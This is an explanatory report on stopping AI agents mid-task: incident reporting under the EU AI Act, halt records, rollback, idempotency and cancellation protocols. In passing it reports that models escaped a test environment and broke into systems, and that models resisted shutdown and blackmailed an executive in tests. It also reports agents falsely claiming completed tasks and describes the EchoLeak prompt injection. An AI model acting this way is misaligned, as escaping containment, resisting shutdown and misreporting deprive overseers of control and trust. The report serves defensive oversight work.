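They then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. They keep the documentation for at least five years. A report must describe the chain of events and what the company did in response, so it would normally mention a halt. As with high-risk systems, though, the halt does not trigger the report.

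These rules faced an early test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Article 2 of the Act gives one reason for doubt, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Some of the most informative halts happen during internal tests of unreleased models, and a company could argue that the Act does not apply to them.

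The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their recent incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission had to ask for the number of incidents, which implies that the reports it receives do not give it a complete picture.

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to request, under Article 93, that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer safety commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November three campaign groups published an open letter, supported by two members of the European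 Parliament, urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market.

Article 93 does not require the Commission or the provider to warn businesses whose agents run on the model. Article 20 would not require a warning either, because it covers high-risk systems and not the models inside them. Unless its contract provided for a warning, a travel company could first learn that the model had been withdrawn when its booking agent stopped working.

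## What the record of a stopped agent should contain, proposals since 2023

The EU's AI Act lets providers choose most of what goes into a log. Since 2023, researchers and governments have made more detailed proposals for agents, mainly about recording what an agent does and much less about recording how somebody stopped it. None of the proposals described below sets out a complete record of a halt, but together they include many of the parts.

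### From recording outputs to recording actions

An agent can buy, delete and send things, so its log has to cover actions and their results, while a chatbot's log needs little more than the user's messages and the model's replies. In 2023, OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* proposed giving users a "ledger" of everything their agent had done. A ledger slows the agent less than asking for approval at each step, but the user learns of a mistake only afterwards. OpenAI therefore wanted actions that users review only in the ledger to be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

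OpenAI also wanted users to be able to shut an agent down gracefully at any time, either completely or for one category of action, for example by revoking its access to a bank account. The same should apply to any sub-agents it has started. In an early proposal for an automatic halt notice, OpenAI suggested that agents prepare for a shutdown in advance. If someone halts an agent that has sent two of five meeting invitations, a script written beforehand would warn the two invitees that the meeting may not happen.

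*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three ways to find out where and how people use agents: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Identifiers are like the watermarks that mark a picture or text as made by AI, but they apply to everything an agent does, including its requests to websites.

Real-time monitoring does not require storing any data. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter that deletes harmful messages without keeping a chat log. A monitor could therefore halt an agent and leave no record of why, unless someone had set it up to keep one.

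One proposal is for activity logs to be more detailed where the risk is higher, with the deployer and the companies whose tools the agent uses keeping separate logs. Investigators may need to combine two agents' logs if the second continues the first one's work, as may happen when someone restarts an agent after a halt.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design AI agents to record their own activities automatically, which is not true of human agents. This should in principle make AI agents easy to follow, but outsiders still see little of what they do.

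### What investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) works from the possible causes of an incident to the information that would reveal each one. The cause might lie in the system, such as a flaw in its training or in the software around the model. It might lie in the context, such as an ambiguous request or a web page containing malicious instructions. The agent might also have overlooked or misunderstood something, chosen badly, or carried out a good plan incorrectly. Several of these causes can combine in one incident.

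They concluded that investigators need three kinds of information:

- activity logs, with every input and output of the model and of the software around it, including the model's written reasoning
- system documentation and access, including the exact model version, a list of recent changes and, in severe cases, access to the system so that investigators can rerun the incident
- information about tools, including what each tool could do, how the agent gained access to it, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use

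An activity log can omit tool information, which is easy to neglect because much of it seems to be in the log already. For example, the log of an agent that operates a browser may consist of screenshots, which will not show what the user agreed to in an earlier session. After a halt, the state of the tools also includes what the agent left behind, such as a full shopping cart or a half-edited file.

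Ezell and colleagues apply their method to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had identified them as malicious and obeyed anyway. They would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to find out.

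The framework's table lists 18 kinds of information, none specifically about a stop. The framework begins with harm, or with a "hazard" that could plausibly have led to harm. An investigator could therefore use it for a halt that narrowly prevented damage, but would have to add the details of the halt.

### Government guidance in 2026

Companies, academics and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 to discuss AI safety, and the resulting principles for managing agents include auditability. Authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards. Developers would build logs that include the plans an agent rejected and the effect of any information it looked up. Deployers would protect those logs from tampering. When agents from several organisations work together, whoever runs the coordinating software would keep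 the records consistent.

The same document treats the ability to stop an agent as a separate principle. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* also separates stopping from logging. It matches common controls to the principles they serve, and lists accountability as a main principle for logging but not for kill switches. This is a gap, because someone may later have to account for the decision to stop an agent.

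The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends giving each agent a unique identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. It also recommends recording whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user, and what authority that user has delegated to it. Under the framework, organisations can require a person to write a justification before approving or rejecting a high-risk action.

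Two of IMDA's case studies illustrate this. Dayos, an automation company, lets an agent close about 60% of its internal IT requests without an engineer, but only where the action is fully reversible. A reviewer checks a sample of the agent's recorded reasoning every two weeks. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for payroll. Each month, the human resources director issues a digital credential that limits which employee records the agent can use and how much it can transfer. Protected hardware blocks anything outside those limits and records the blocked action, the kind of entry that SWE-agent's own log left out.

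In June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) added rules for agents to its technical standard for government bodies. Authorised staff must be able to step in, and these bodies must design auditable fail-safes, such as automatic rollbacks, and set minimum technical requirements for kill switches. Requiring auditable fail-safes comes close to requiring that every stop leave a record, but the standard lists kill switches separately from the fail-safes that must be auditable. That part of the standard also does not list what a record of either should contain. The agency gives an agent that is not allowed to delete audit logs as one example of what staff should monitor closely.

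Many products fall well short of this guidance. The 2025 AI Agent Index found no documented way to stop four of its 30 agents, even though they act autonomously. For some business platforms, the only documented option was to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. Twelve of the 30 offered no usage monitoring, or only told users when they had reached a usage limit. The Index relies largely on public documentation, so some of these products may have undocumented features.

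### A record for one halted run

Suppose a travel company requires its booking agent to hold a seat on a new flight before it cancels the old ticket. At 14:02 the agent cancels the old ticket before holding a new seat. A monitor raises an alarm at 14:04, but the supervisor does not order a halt until 14:41, when the agent is about to pay for another flight.

The table shows a completed record for this invented case. "Proposed" means that a source recommends keeping the information, and "adapted" means that a source recommends it for a different event or purpose. "Inferred" fields have no direct source and are based on what the people affected by a halt would need to know.

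| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, version and run | Booking agent 12, model version 4.1, run 8830 | Proposed by Ezell and colleagues and IMDA |
| Who or what ordered the halt | Duty supervisor, staff number 207, after the monitor's alarm at 14:04 | Inferred |
| Authority for the halt | Company rule that duty supervisors may halt any booking run | Adapted from IMDA, which recommends recording the authority given to agents |
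| Stated reason | Code: "broke a booking rule". Note added at 15:10: "Agent cancelled the old ticket before holding a seat" | Adapted from IMDA's written justifications for approvals and rejections |
| Time of order and of actual stop | Order at 14:41:05, process ended at 14:41:19 | Adapted from the timestamps that Ezell and colleagues recommend for logs |
| Completed actions | Agent cancelled the old ticket, and the airline confirmed at 14:03 | Proposed by OpenAI |
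| Pending actions | Agent sent a $640 payment at 14:41:12. No reply, outcome unknown | Proposed by Ezell and colleagues, who would keep attempted actions |
| State of tools | No seat held. New flight still in the airline's basket | Proposed by Ezell and colleagues |
| Sub-agents | One, searching for hotels, ended at 14:41:20 | Inferred from OpenAI's advice that users should be able to stop them |
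| Credentials revoked | Payment key at 14:42:30. Airline key still active | Inferred |
| Parties notified | Traveller and airport-car program at 14:46. Model provider not told | Inferred |
| Restart | Operations manager approved a new run at 15:25, after the bank confirmed that the payment had failed | Inferred |

The agent sent the payment seven seconds after the supervisor ordered it to stop and seven seconds before it actually stopped. If the record gave only one time for the stop, a reader could not tell whether the supervisor had acted too late or the switch had been slow. Something other than the agent's own software should record when the agent actually stops, because Joshi's program recorded a command as aborted while the command was still running.

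Entries for things that did not happen are also useful. If the credentials field were blank, a reader could not tell whether the airline key was still active or somebody had forgotten to fill in the field. In this case, the agent's replacement could still use that key.

Nobody could complete this record at 14:41, because the explanation, the result of the payment and the restart come later. The program can fill in the agent, the times and the actions automatically, and the supervisor only has to choose a code. Each later addition should be a new entry, so that a tamper-evident log can still show what the company knew at the time.

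The list of pending actions is the most urgent part to save. The Digital Transformation Agency describes an agent's "state" as information that disappears after the task ends, including pending and executed tool calls. Without write-ahead logging, halting the agent may erase the list.

Some products already record a decision to continue. LangChain's approval software, for example, pauses before chosen tool calls until a person approves, edits or rejects each one. After a full halt, however, somebody can start a new run without reopening the old one, so the record of the new run should include the number of the halted run.

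An override needs less: the blocked or reversed action, the rule or person responsible, the reason, and what the agent did next.

### Whether the stated reason is accurate

When a doctor orders two drugs that may interact, prescribing software shows a warning that the doctor can often dismiss only by choosing or typing a reason. Doctors have been giving software such reasons for decades. A supervisor who has to explain halting an AI agent while busy with something else is in a similar position.

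Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewed 496 overridden warnings about drug interactions in primary care and judged about 68% of the overrides appropriate. In 121 of the appropriate cases, the clinician's stated reason was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. Patient records showed that only 43 of the 121 (36%) had done so, which made the stated reason a poor guide to what happened next. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode warnings most often, so others may do better, and some may have monitored patients without recording it.

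*Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014), a larger study, covered 157,483 warnings, of which clinicians overrode 53%. On average, 53% of the overrides reviewed were judged appropriate, ranging from 12% for warnings about kidney function to 92% for allergies. Whether an override was appropriate is separate from whether the logged reason was true, since a supervisor can be right to halt an agent and still pick the wrong reason code from the menu.

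The stated reason for a halt is best checked against the other fields in the record. "Broke a booking rule" is easy to check because the log shows a cancellation with no seat held. "Will call the airline" is a promise, so the record should later show whether anyone called. If nearly every halt has the same reason code, staff may be choosing the first item on the list.

Requiring a written reason before a halt would be a mistake, because the agent would keep working while the supervisor typed. The company can ask for the explanation afterwards. IMDA suggests a justification before a decision, which makes more sense for approving an action, where a careful delay does little damage.

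The agent's own explanation deserves even more caution. OpenAI warned that a model asked to justify its behaviour afterwards is likely to make up its reasoning. Reasoning the model wrote during the run is better evidence, but the model may not have relied on it. An AI monitor's explanations have the same weakness, and a malicious instruction that hijacks the agent may also hijack a monitor that reads it. The record of an automatic halt should therefore contain the exact rule or threshold that triggered the halt, the input the monitor received, and any explanation the monitor wrote.

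### Personal data and surveillance of staff

A detailed record of an agent's work often reveals details of its user's life. Chan and colleagues argue that as agents take over more of what people do, information about an agent may amount to information about its user. Companies or governments could use that information for surveillance. OpenAI also warned that people may censor themselves if they know their agent is being monitored, even for their benefit.

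A halt record can avoid exposing much of the sensitive information in a log by pointing to the log instead of copying from it. Ezell and colleagues suggest a similar split for incident reports, which would contain redacted logs while the company kept fuller ones for investigators. Australian agencies also have to consider the model's written reasoning, which might repeat a citizen's medical history. Where that could happen, the Digital Transformation Agency suggests keeping a separate explanation of the decision that auditors can check.

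The record also shows that the supervisor, staff number 207, took 37 minutes to respond to an alarm. This could be grounds for discipline or evidence that the company had given one person too many agents to watch.

IMDA recommends measuring how often people reject or change an agent's actions, and how long they take to review them. It regards a low override rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, whereas in California a high rate made a company look bad. IMDA also suggests using data analysis to find "outlier" overseers, whose decisions differ greatly from the norm and who may be careless or working with an attacker. But if most of a team approves everything, the outlier may be the only one paying attention. Employees who know that the company looks for outliers also have a reason to stop agents about as often as everyone else does.

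Leaving out the person's identity would also be a problem, because a company must be able to verify who gave an order. In Perez's case, a stranger got an agent to delete its files by copying the owner's display name. As a compromise, Chan and colleagues propose varying how much detail and how many records each reader gets. A manager comparing teams could receive only totals. An investigator could request the identity behind one halt by giving a compelling reason and, where appropriate, getting approval from an independent adjudicator. This works less well in a small company, where everyone knows who was on duty when an agent was halted.

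### How long to keep it

Halt records take up too little storage for size to be a serious obstacle to keeping them. If each is two kilobytes, a million take up two gigabytes. Full activity logs are much larger, particularly if they include screenshots, and contain far more personal data.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a limited period by default, and for longer when an incident needs investigation or when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account. In 2025 they reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. A deployer with such an agreement has to keep its own log, and the provider may have no record to check it against.

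Thirty days is too short for some disputes, because a traveller may notice a wrong charge only on a later card statement. The AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply to a booking agent. Chan and colleagues also consider harms that emerge slowly. If an agent chooses whom a company hires, for example, bias may become visible only after many decisions, possibly long after the agent has stopped running.

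Duties to delete data can conflict with keeping logs. Logs that identify people can fall under the EU's data protection law, which restricts keeping personal data for longer than necessary. In one standard, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies that shut down an AI system to ensure that each agent's logs are "properly removed or repurposed". Elsewhere in the standard, it calls for agencies to secure a decommissioned agent's logs and capture whatever their record-keeping duties require. If an agency permanently halted an agent after a serious failure and read only the instruction on removal, it could delete the evidence it needed to explain the failure.

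Deployers can reduce the conflict by setting separate retention periods. They could keep the short halt record for years, removing personal details once nobody needs them, and delete the full log after a few months. An unplanned halt would automatically suspend deletion of that run's log. The suspension needs an end date and a named person who can extend it, or "pending investigation" will become a reason to keep everything. At the travel company, that person should probably not be the supervisor who ordered the halt.

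## Unfinished work and dependent systems when an agent stops mid-task

Halting an agent prevents its next action but does not undo its earlier ones. An agent that stops after paying for goods but before arranging their delivery can leave its owner worse off than if it had finished or never started. Similarly, Waymo's stalled cars blocked junctions even though they didn't hit anything. Database researchers worked on a version of this problem in the 1980s, and most designs for recovering from a halted agent borrow from their work.

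### Sagas and compensating actions

A database transaction is a group of changes that must take effect together or not at all. A bank transfer, for example, must never take money from one account without adding it to the other. Databases traditionally guarantee this by locking the records until the transaction finishes. A lock that lasts a few milliseconds goes unnoticed, but if a transaction takes hours, anyone else who needs those records may have to wait until it finishes.

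*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones (T1, T2, T3) and letting other users' transactions run in between. Each step has a compensating transaction (C1, C2, C3). If the sequence stops after T2, the database either completes the remaining steps or runs C2 and then C1 to "amend" the partial work. Amending may not fully erase that work's effects, because other users may already have seen or used the result of T1.

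An agent's run is much like a saga, since a purchasing agent, for example, cannot lock a supplier's database while it works. The main difference is that a programmer writes a saga's steps in advance, while an agent chooses its steps as it goes. *SagaLLM* (2025), which applies sagas to teams of planning agents, therefore saves each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning to help compensate for it later. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), SagaLLM relies on a language model to choose the right compensating operation and fill in its details, and the model may get either wrong.

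A company can avoid some of that risk by deciding beforehand how to reverse each kind of action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions in advance into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit permission for the last group. It also notes that reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with other agents working at the same time.

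The non-compensable group may be large. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 tools that do more than read information, they put 115 in their least reversible class. This class includes sending content to outsiders, because deleting a message does not make its readers forget it. The ratings are preliminary. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, only 75 of 148 new ratings matched the originals. In most of the other cases, Sufi rated the tool harder to reverse.

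### Checkpoints and idempotency keys

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run's state from which the program can continue after a stop. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), the program can always roll back the text it sends to the model by cutting off the end, but it can only sometimes roll back changes to the outside world. If the program restores a checkpoint from just before a payment, the text no longer includes a record of the payment, but the supplier still has the money.

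*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its working environment together, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt. It treats calls to outside services as irreversible and replays their results from its log, so the agent does not make them again.

Rolling back an agent's context can fail to remove the influence of abandoned work. A model's server stores intermediate calculations to avoid processing the same text twice. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that after the program had abandoned part of a run and removed it from the text, leftover calculations still changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases. Rebuilding the stored calculations fixed all 25.

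An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but charging a card $50 is not. An idempotency key gives the charge the same protection:

1. The program creates a unique code for the charge and saves it.
2. It sends the code with the request.
3. The payment service makes the charge and stores the code with the result.
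4. If the same code arrives again, the service returns the stored result without charging the card.

Saving the key, the first step, matters most when somebody might kill the agent. If the program has not saved the key, a restarted run will create a new one, and the service will treat the repeated request as a new purchase. The write-ahead log, which records each action before the program takes it, is a natural place for the key.

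### A purchasing agent killed halfway

Suppose a factory's purchasing agent is buying $18,000 worth of machine parts. It pays the supplier, reserves a lorry for Thursday and requests a delivery slot from the warehouse's booking program. At 10:07, before a reply arrives, an engineer kills the agent, and the log shows how far it got.

| Step | Last log entry | To finish the job | To undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
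| Pay the supplier | Supplier confirmed at 10:02 | Nothing | Request a refund, less a 10% fee |
| Reserve the lorry | Carrier confirmed at 10:04 | Nothing | Cancel, free of charge until noon |
| Book a delivery slot | Agent sent the request at 10:06, no reply | Ask the warehouse, and book if there is no slot | Ask the warehouse, and cancel any slot |

If a program automatically restarts the agent from the beginning, the agent will pay another $18,000 and reserve a second lorry. Restarting from a checkpoint made at 10:03 would avoid the second payment but not the second lorry. If the agent had used idempotency keys and the program had saved them, the supplier and the carrier could recognise the repeated payment and booking.

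Staff then have to decide whether to finish the purchase or undo it. Finishing it takes one call to the warehouse, while undoing it costs $1,800 and leaves the factory without parts. Running the compensating actions automatically after every halt would therefore be a mistake. They make more sense if the engineer killed the agent because it had ordered the wrong parts.

Even then, undoing the steps in the usual reverse order could leave the factory owning parts it could not collect, because staff would cancel the lorry before asking for the refund, and the supplier might refuse. Settling the refund first is safer, as long as the supplier answers before noon.

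The factory should notify people in roughly this order:

1. Purchasing staff, and whoever controls automatic restarts, need to know at once, because a restarted agent could pay again within seconds.
2. The warehouse can find out whether the slot exists, which resolves the only unknown outcome.
3. The supplier needs to know before it dispatches the parts, if the factory may cancel.
4. The carrier needs to know before noon, if the factory may not need the lorry.
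5. The production planner, who has scheduled work that depends on the parts, needs a revised delivery date.
6. The accounts department can wait until it next matches payments to orders.

The order depends on how soon a lack of information would cause problems, so different deadlines would change it. If production were due to start that afternoon, the planner would move up to second.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever controls the environment an agent runs in responsible for halting the agent and, where necessary, reversing its effects. In this case that is the factory, perhaps together with a cloud company. Neither controls the supplier's bank account, so the factory can only ask for its money back.

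### Cancelling a tool call

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent's program is the "client", and each tool runs on a "server". As in many technical standards, "must" marks a requirement, while "should" allows exceptions for good reason.

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), part of the 28 July 2026 version, a client should cancel a request it no longer needs. The server should then stop the work and not reply, though it may ignore the cancellation if it has already finished or cannot stop. The client may therefore never learn whether the action took effect.

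Over a web connection, the client cancels a request by closing the connection, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. Killing the agent therefore normally cancels its open requests, but the server cannot distinguish a deliberate halt from a network failure. When the client and server communicate through standard input and output, the client has to send a cancellation message, which can include a reason, but a killed program cannot send this message.

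The July version also removed a way to resume broken connections. Model Context Protocol (2026) now requires the client to resend an interrupted request with a new ID. If the warehouse had booked the slot just before the connection broke, the repeat could book a second one. The request ID cannot prevent this because it changes, so the warehouse's tool would need to accept a separate idempotency key.

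*Tasks*, an official extension to the Model Context Protocol, covers longer jobs. The server returns a task ID, which the client uses to check progress. The server must acknowledge a cancellation but does not have to stop the work, and the task may still end as "completed". The client may delete its information about the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. This saves memory, but an investigator may later need that information.

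Killing the agent does not send a task cancellation, so the task will probably continue. The extension recommends that clients save task IDs where they will survive a crash. The July version also removed the function that listed a client's tasks, so a restarted agent without the ID may have no way to find its unfinished work. The server may delete a task once its time limit has passed.

### Learning that another agent has stopped

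Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to other agents, so the caller may be a dependent system. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is designed for agents that may be "opaque" to each other. The Agentic AI Foundation says a caller receives a description of the other agent, a task ID and the states the task passes through, but cannot see the agent's plan, memory or tools.

Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists task states including submitted, working, completed, failed and canceled. If the factory's planning software had given the purchase to the agent through A2A, the "canceled" state alone would show that no delivery was coming from that task, but not that the agent had already paid.

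The caller can also ask to cancel a task, but the request may fail because the task may have already finished or may not support cancellation, according to pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, the documentation for one A2A client. The caller gets back the task's updated state.

An agent can also send push notifications to a web address the caller has chosen, which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists as an optional capability. Svix's *a2a push notifications* says each developer has to decide how to sign the messages, when to retry a failed delivery and what delivery log to keep. Svix sells a service that does this, so it has an interest in stressing how much is left to developers.

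An orderly shutdown gives the agent's software time to change the task's state and send a notification. After a kill, the task may stay marked "working" until somebody corrects it, and the planning software could wait for days. The deployer can reduce this risk by running the notification service separately from the agent, so that the service keeps running after the kill.

A dependent system can also set a deadline. MCP recommends a time limit for every request, and a maximum that applies even if progress messages keep arriving. The factory's planning software could treat an hour without an update as a halt and alert a person. This works even if the stopped agent sends nothing, but shortening the deadline to get a faster response will cause more false alarms.

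### Actions that take effect after the stop

Research on recovery is recent and limited. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back changes, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. Several experiments from the second half of 2026 have tested parts of the recovery process.

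Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks, including LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft Agent Framework. In each one, at least one action that a pause, cancellation or timeout was meant to block still took effect. The tests recorded when each action took effect and used short scripted programs without a language model, so the failures came from the frameworks themselves.

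The most common failure involved parallel actions. For example, if the purchasing agent requests approval for a payment and reserves a lorry in the same step, the framework pauses the payment, but the reservation goes ahead while the supervisor is still deciding. This happened in all five frameworks that support approval requests before an action. Some frameworks also let a tool finish its work after they had reported the run as cancelled or timed out.

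Khan then ran the test with real models. The action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, including every run where the model planned the two actions in parallel. In more realistic customer service tasks, models made their changes one at a time and the problem did not arise, so it may be rare in everyday use. However, an attacker could trigger it deliberately with malicious instructions.

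Khan proposes SoundGate, a separate program that every outside action must pass through. It holds actions during a pause, discards rejected ones, detects repeats and blocks new ones after a cancellation. It blocked all the failures found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. But it can control only the actions that pass through it and cannot recall an email that has already been sent.

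These results are another reason why the stop time in a halt notice should come from a source outside the agent rather than from the framework's own report.

### Resuming a stopped run

In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) examined how five frameworks continue after an interruption. Their documentation differs on whether finished work runs again. According to its documentation, CrewAI does not rerun finished work, but in the tests it repeated completed steps that had outside effects. The LlamaIndex Workflows documentation tells developers that some steps will run again and that they must make this safe. LangGraph did not repeat completed tasks after an orderly pause, but it did after a real kill, even though it had already saved their results.

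Two people resuming the same run can also duplicate an action. When several processes answered a single LangGraph approval request at once, nearly all of them carried out the approved action, and in 36 of 40 set-ups every one did. If two supervisors approve the same $18,000 payment, the supplier could receive it twice. Khan fixed the duplication by letting only the first process claim the approval.

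### Avoiding duplicate actions

An agent often restarts without information on whether its last request succeeded. Li (2026) studied this uncertainty in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, using 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models. Agents did tasks such as billing customers and announcing software releases, while the simulation lost replies, delayed requests or delivered requests twice.

In the simplest case, where an action had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, leading models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes because they checked, found nothing and tried again. The duplication rate was 74% when the network delivered a request twice.

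Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose a payment request times out and either never reaches the supplier or takes effect after a delay of δ. Until then, the agent sees no payment in either case. An agent that always completes the purchase when the request is lost must pay again within some time T. Let λ be the time a completed payment takes to appear in the supplier's records. If δ is longer than T + λ, the agent will also pay again when the request is only delayed, and the supplier will be paid twice.

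Waiting before the check helps if somebody knows the longest possible delay. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent completed the task without duplicating an action.

| Method | Delay of 90 seconds | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average time with the longer delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
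| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Every service accepts idempotency keys | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

Across a wider set of faults, offering keys on every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. Agents used the keys in 98% of episodes without special prompting. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent its first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "retry1" to it. The program that runs the agent could prevent both mistakes by managing the keys itself.

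Li's experiment did not terminate any agents, so each could still refer to its earlier requests. A restarted agent may have less of that history and perform worse. The experiment also used simulated services, and a factory cannot force a real supplier to accept idempotency keys.

Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, so after a restart, staff should check the bank's or supplier's records rather than rely on the agent's summary. They should also count errors they have since corrected, as Li does, because a customer whose second charge was refunded still went without that money for a while.

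Duplicates were less common on services that offered no way to check an action's outcome (13%) than on those that did (about 30%). When they could not check, leading models asked a person for help in 87% of cases. A restarted agent could likewise ask before repeating an irreversible action whose outcome it cannot establish.

### Undoing work that others have built on

According to Waghmare and Sufi, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if it was saved in full, the person or agent restoring it already has the authority to do so, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Their experiments show what can go wrong when other people keep working after the agent stops.

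In one experiment, an agent edited a file, and in some cases a colleague then edited it. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit along with any the colleague had made. Merging the two versions of the file kept the colleague's edit if the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. Similarly, deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but also deleted a row that someone else had since added.

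Before anyone reverses a halted agent's work, the deployer should find out who has used or changed it since. A technical check that the old state has returned would pass even if the reversal had destroyed later work. This is another reason to notify dependent systems quickly, because the longer they keep building on the agent's work, the more a reversal can destroy.

### Stopping at once or in order

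*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a paper from the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes three factors for deciding how closely to monitor an agent: the stakes of its actions, whether someone can reverse them, and its "affordances", meaning what its design allows it to do. The paper lists financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. It lists work in a test environment as reversible, along with actions through outside services that sometimes allow reversal. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs more monitoring than one that follows a fixed procedure.

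The same factors can guide the choice of how to stop. If the agent is only drafting a document, an orderly stop does little harm and saves the draft. If it is about to transfer money in error, even a few seconds' delay could be too long. When an agent can choose its own tools, nobody can write a complete cleanup procedure in advance, so a person may have to finish the work. The best place for a planned pause is just before an irreversible step. For the purchasing agent, that is before it pays the supplier, since a pause afterwards leaves the factory with parts it has bought but cannot receive.

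The Partnership's classification is too coarse for some actions. A bank transfer to a supplier may be irreversible in practice. A card payment may be refundable, but it still needs protection because the refund can take days and leave the factory short of cash.

Perez describes how other industries manage the trade-off. An ordinary stop slows an escalator gently, while the emergency button stops it immediately and can make riders fall. In a chemical plant, an abrupt shutdown can cause the explosion or leak it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the equipment down in a set order. US workplace safety law requires that even a court-ordered halt allow work to end "in a safe and orderly manner". On a railway, stopping one train affects those behind it, so controllers have to coordinate the stop across the network.

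A deployer can combine both kinds of stop by immediately blocking any new outside action while keeping the log, the agent's saved state and its list of pending requests. A person or a separate program, with its own credentials, can then check those requests and finish them or compensate for them. Within seconds, the agent can no longer do further damage, and the cleanup can take as long as it needs. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called STRATUS, in which a dedicated "undo agent" reverses earlier actions.

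Blocking all of an agent's actions is dangerous if its next action would have prevented harm. For example, an agent that has switched off a cooling pump for maintenance should not lose access before someone switches the pump back on. Deployers need to identify such cases in advance and assign the job of making the equipment safe to something that will keep working after the agent stops. The Singapore document also recommends matching the response to the seriousness of the problem, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating it or shutting it down completely.

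### Warning the agent before stopping it

An orderly stop is easiest if the agent does its own cleanup, since it may know about unfinished work that is not in the log. But the agent then has to learn that it is about to stop, and it may use the remaining time to avoid the shutdown or hide evidence.

The evidence for this risk comes mostly from artificial tests that Perez reviews, including the shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues. Most models in those experiments were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the developer's standing instructions rather than the user's message. In an Anthropic study, models facing shutdown in a simulated company blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. A benchmark with realistic, harmless scenarios found a lower rate of shutdown resistance, about 16%, but that is still far too high for a company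 to rely on a misbehaving agent to clean up after itself.

The deployer should decide whether to warn the agent based on the reason for the stop. If a purchasing agent has reached the end of the working day, the deployer can forbid new purchases and give it two minutes to save its notes. If the agent may be following an attacker's instructions or trying to avoid oversight, the deployer should cut off its access first and give notice afterwards.

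This also affects how the deployer tells everyone else. An agent that can read the company's email or chat could learn of a planned shutdown from a message meant for staff. In a suspicious case, the few people carrying out the stop should arrange it through a channel the agent cannot reach, and the general halt notice should go out only after they have confirmed that the agent's access no longer works.

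Dependent systems then get no advance warning, which will disrupt some of them. The deployer can limit the damage by agreeing on a fallback with their operators long before any particular stop. For example, the warehouse might agree to hold an unconfirmed delivery slot for 24 hours, and the production planner might keep a day's worth of spare parts. The agent would not learn from either arrangement when a shutdown was coming.

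## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

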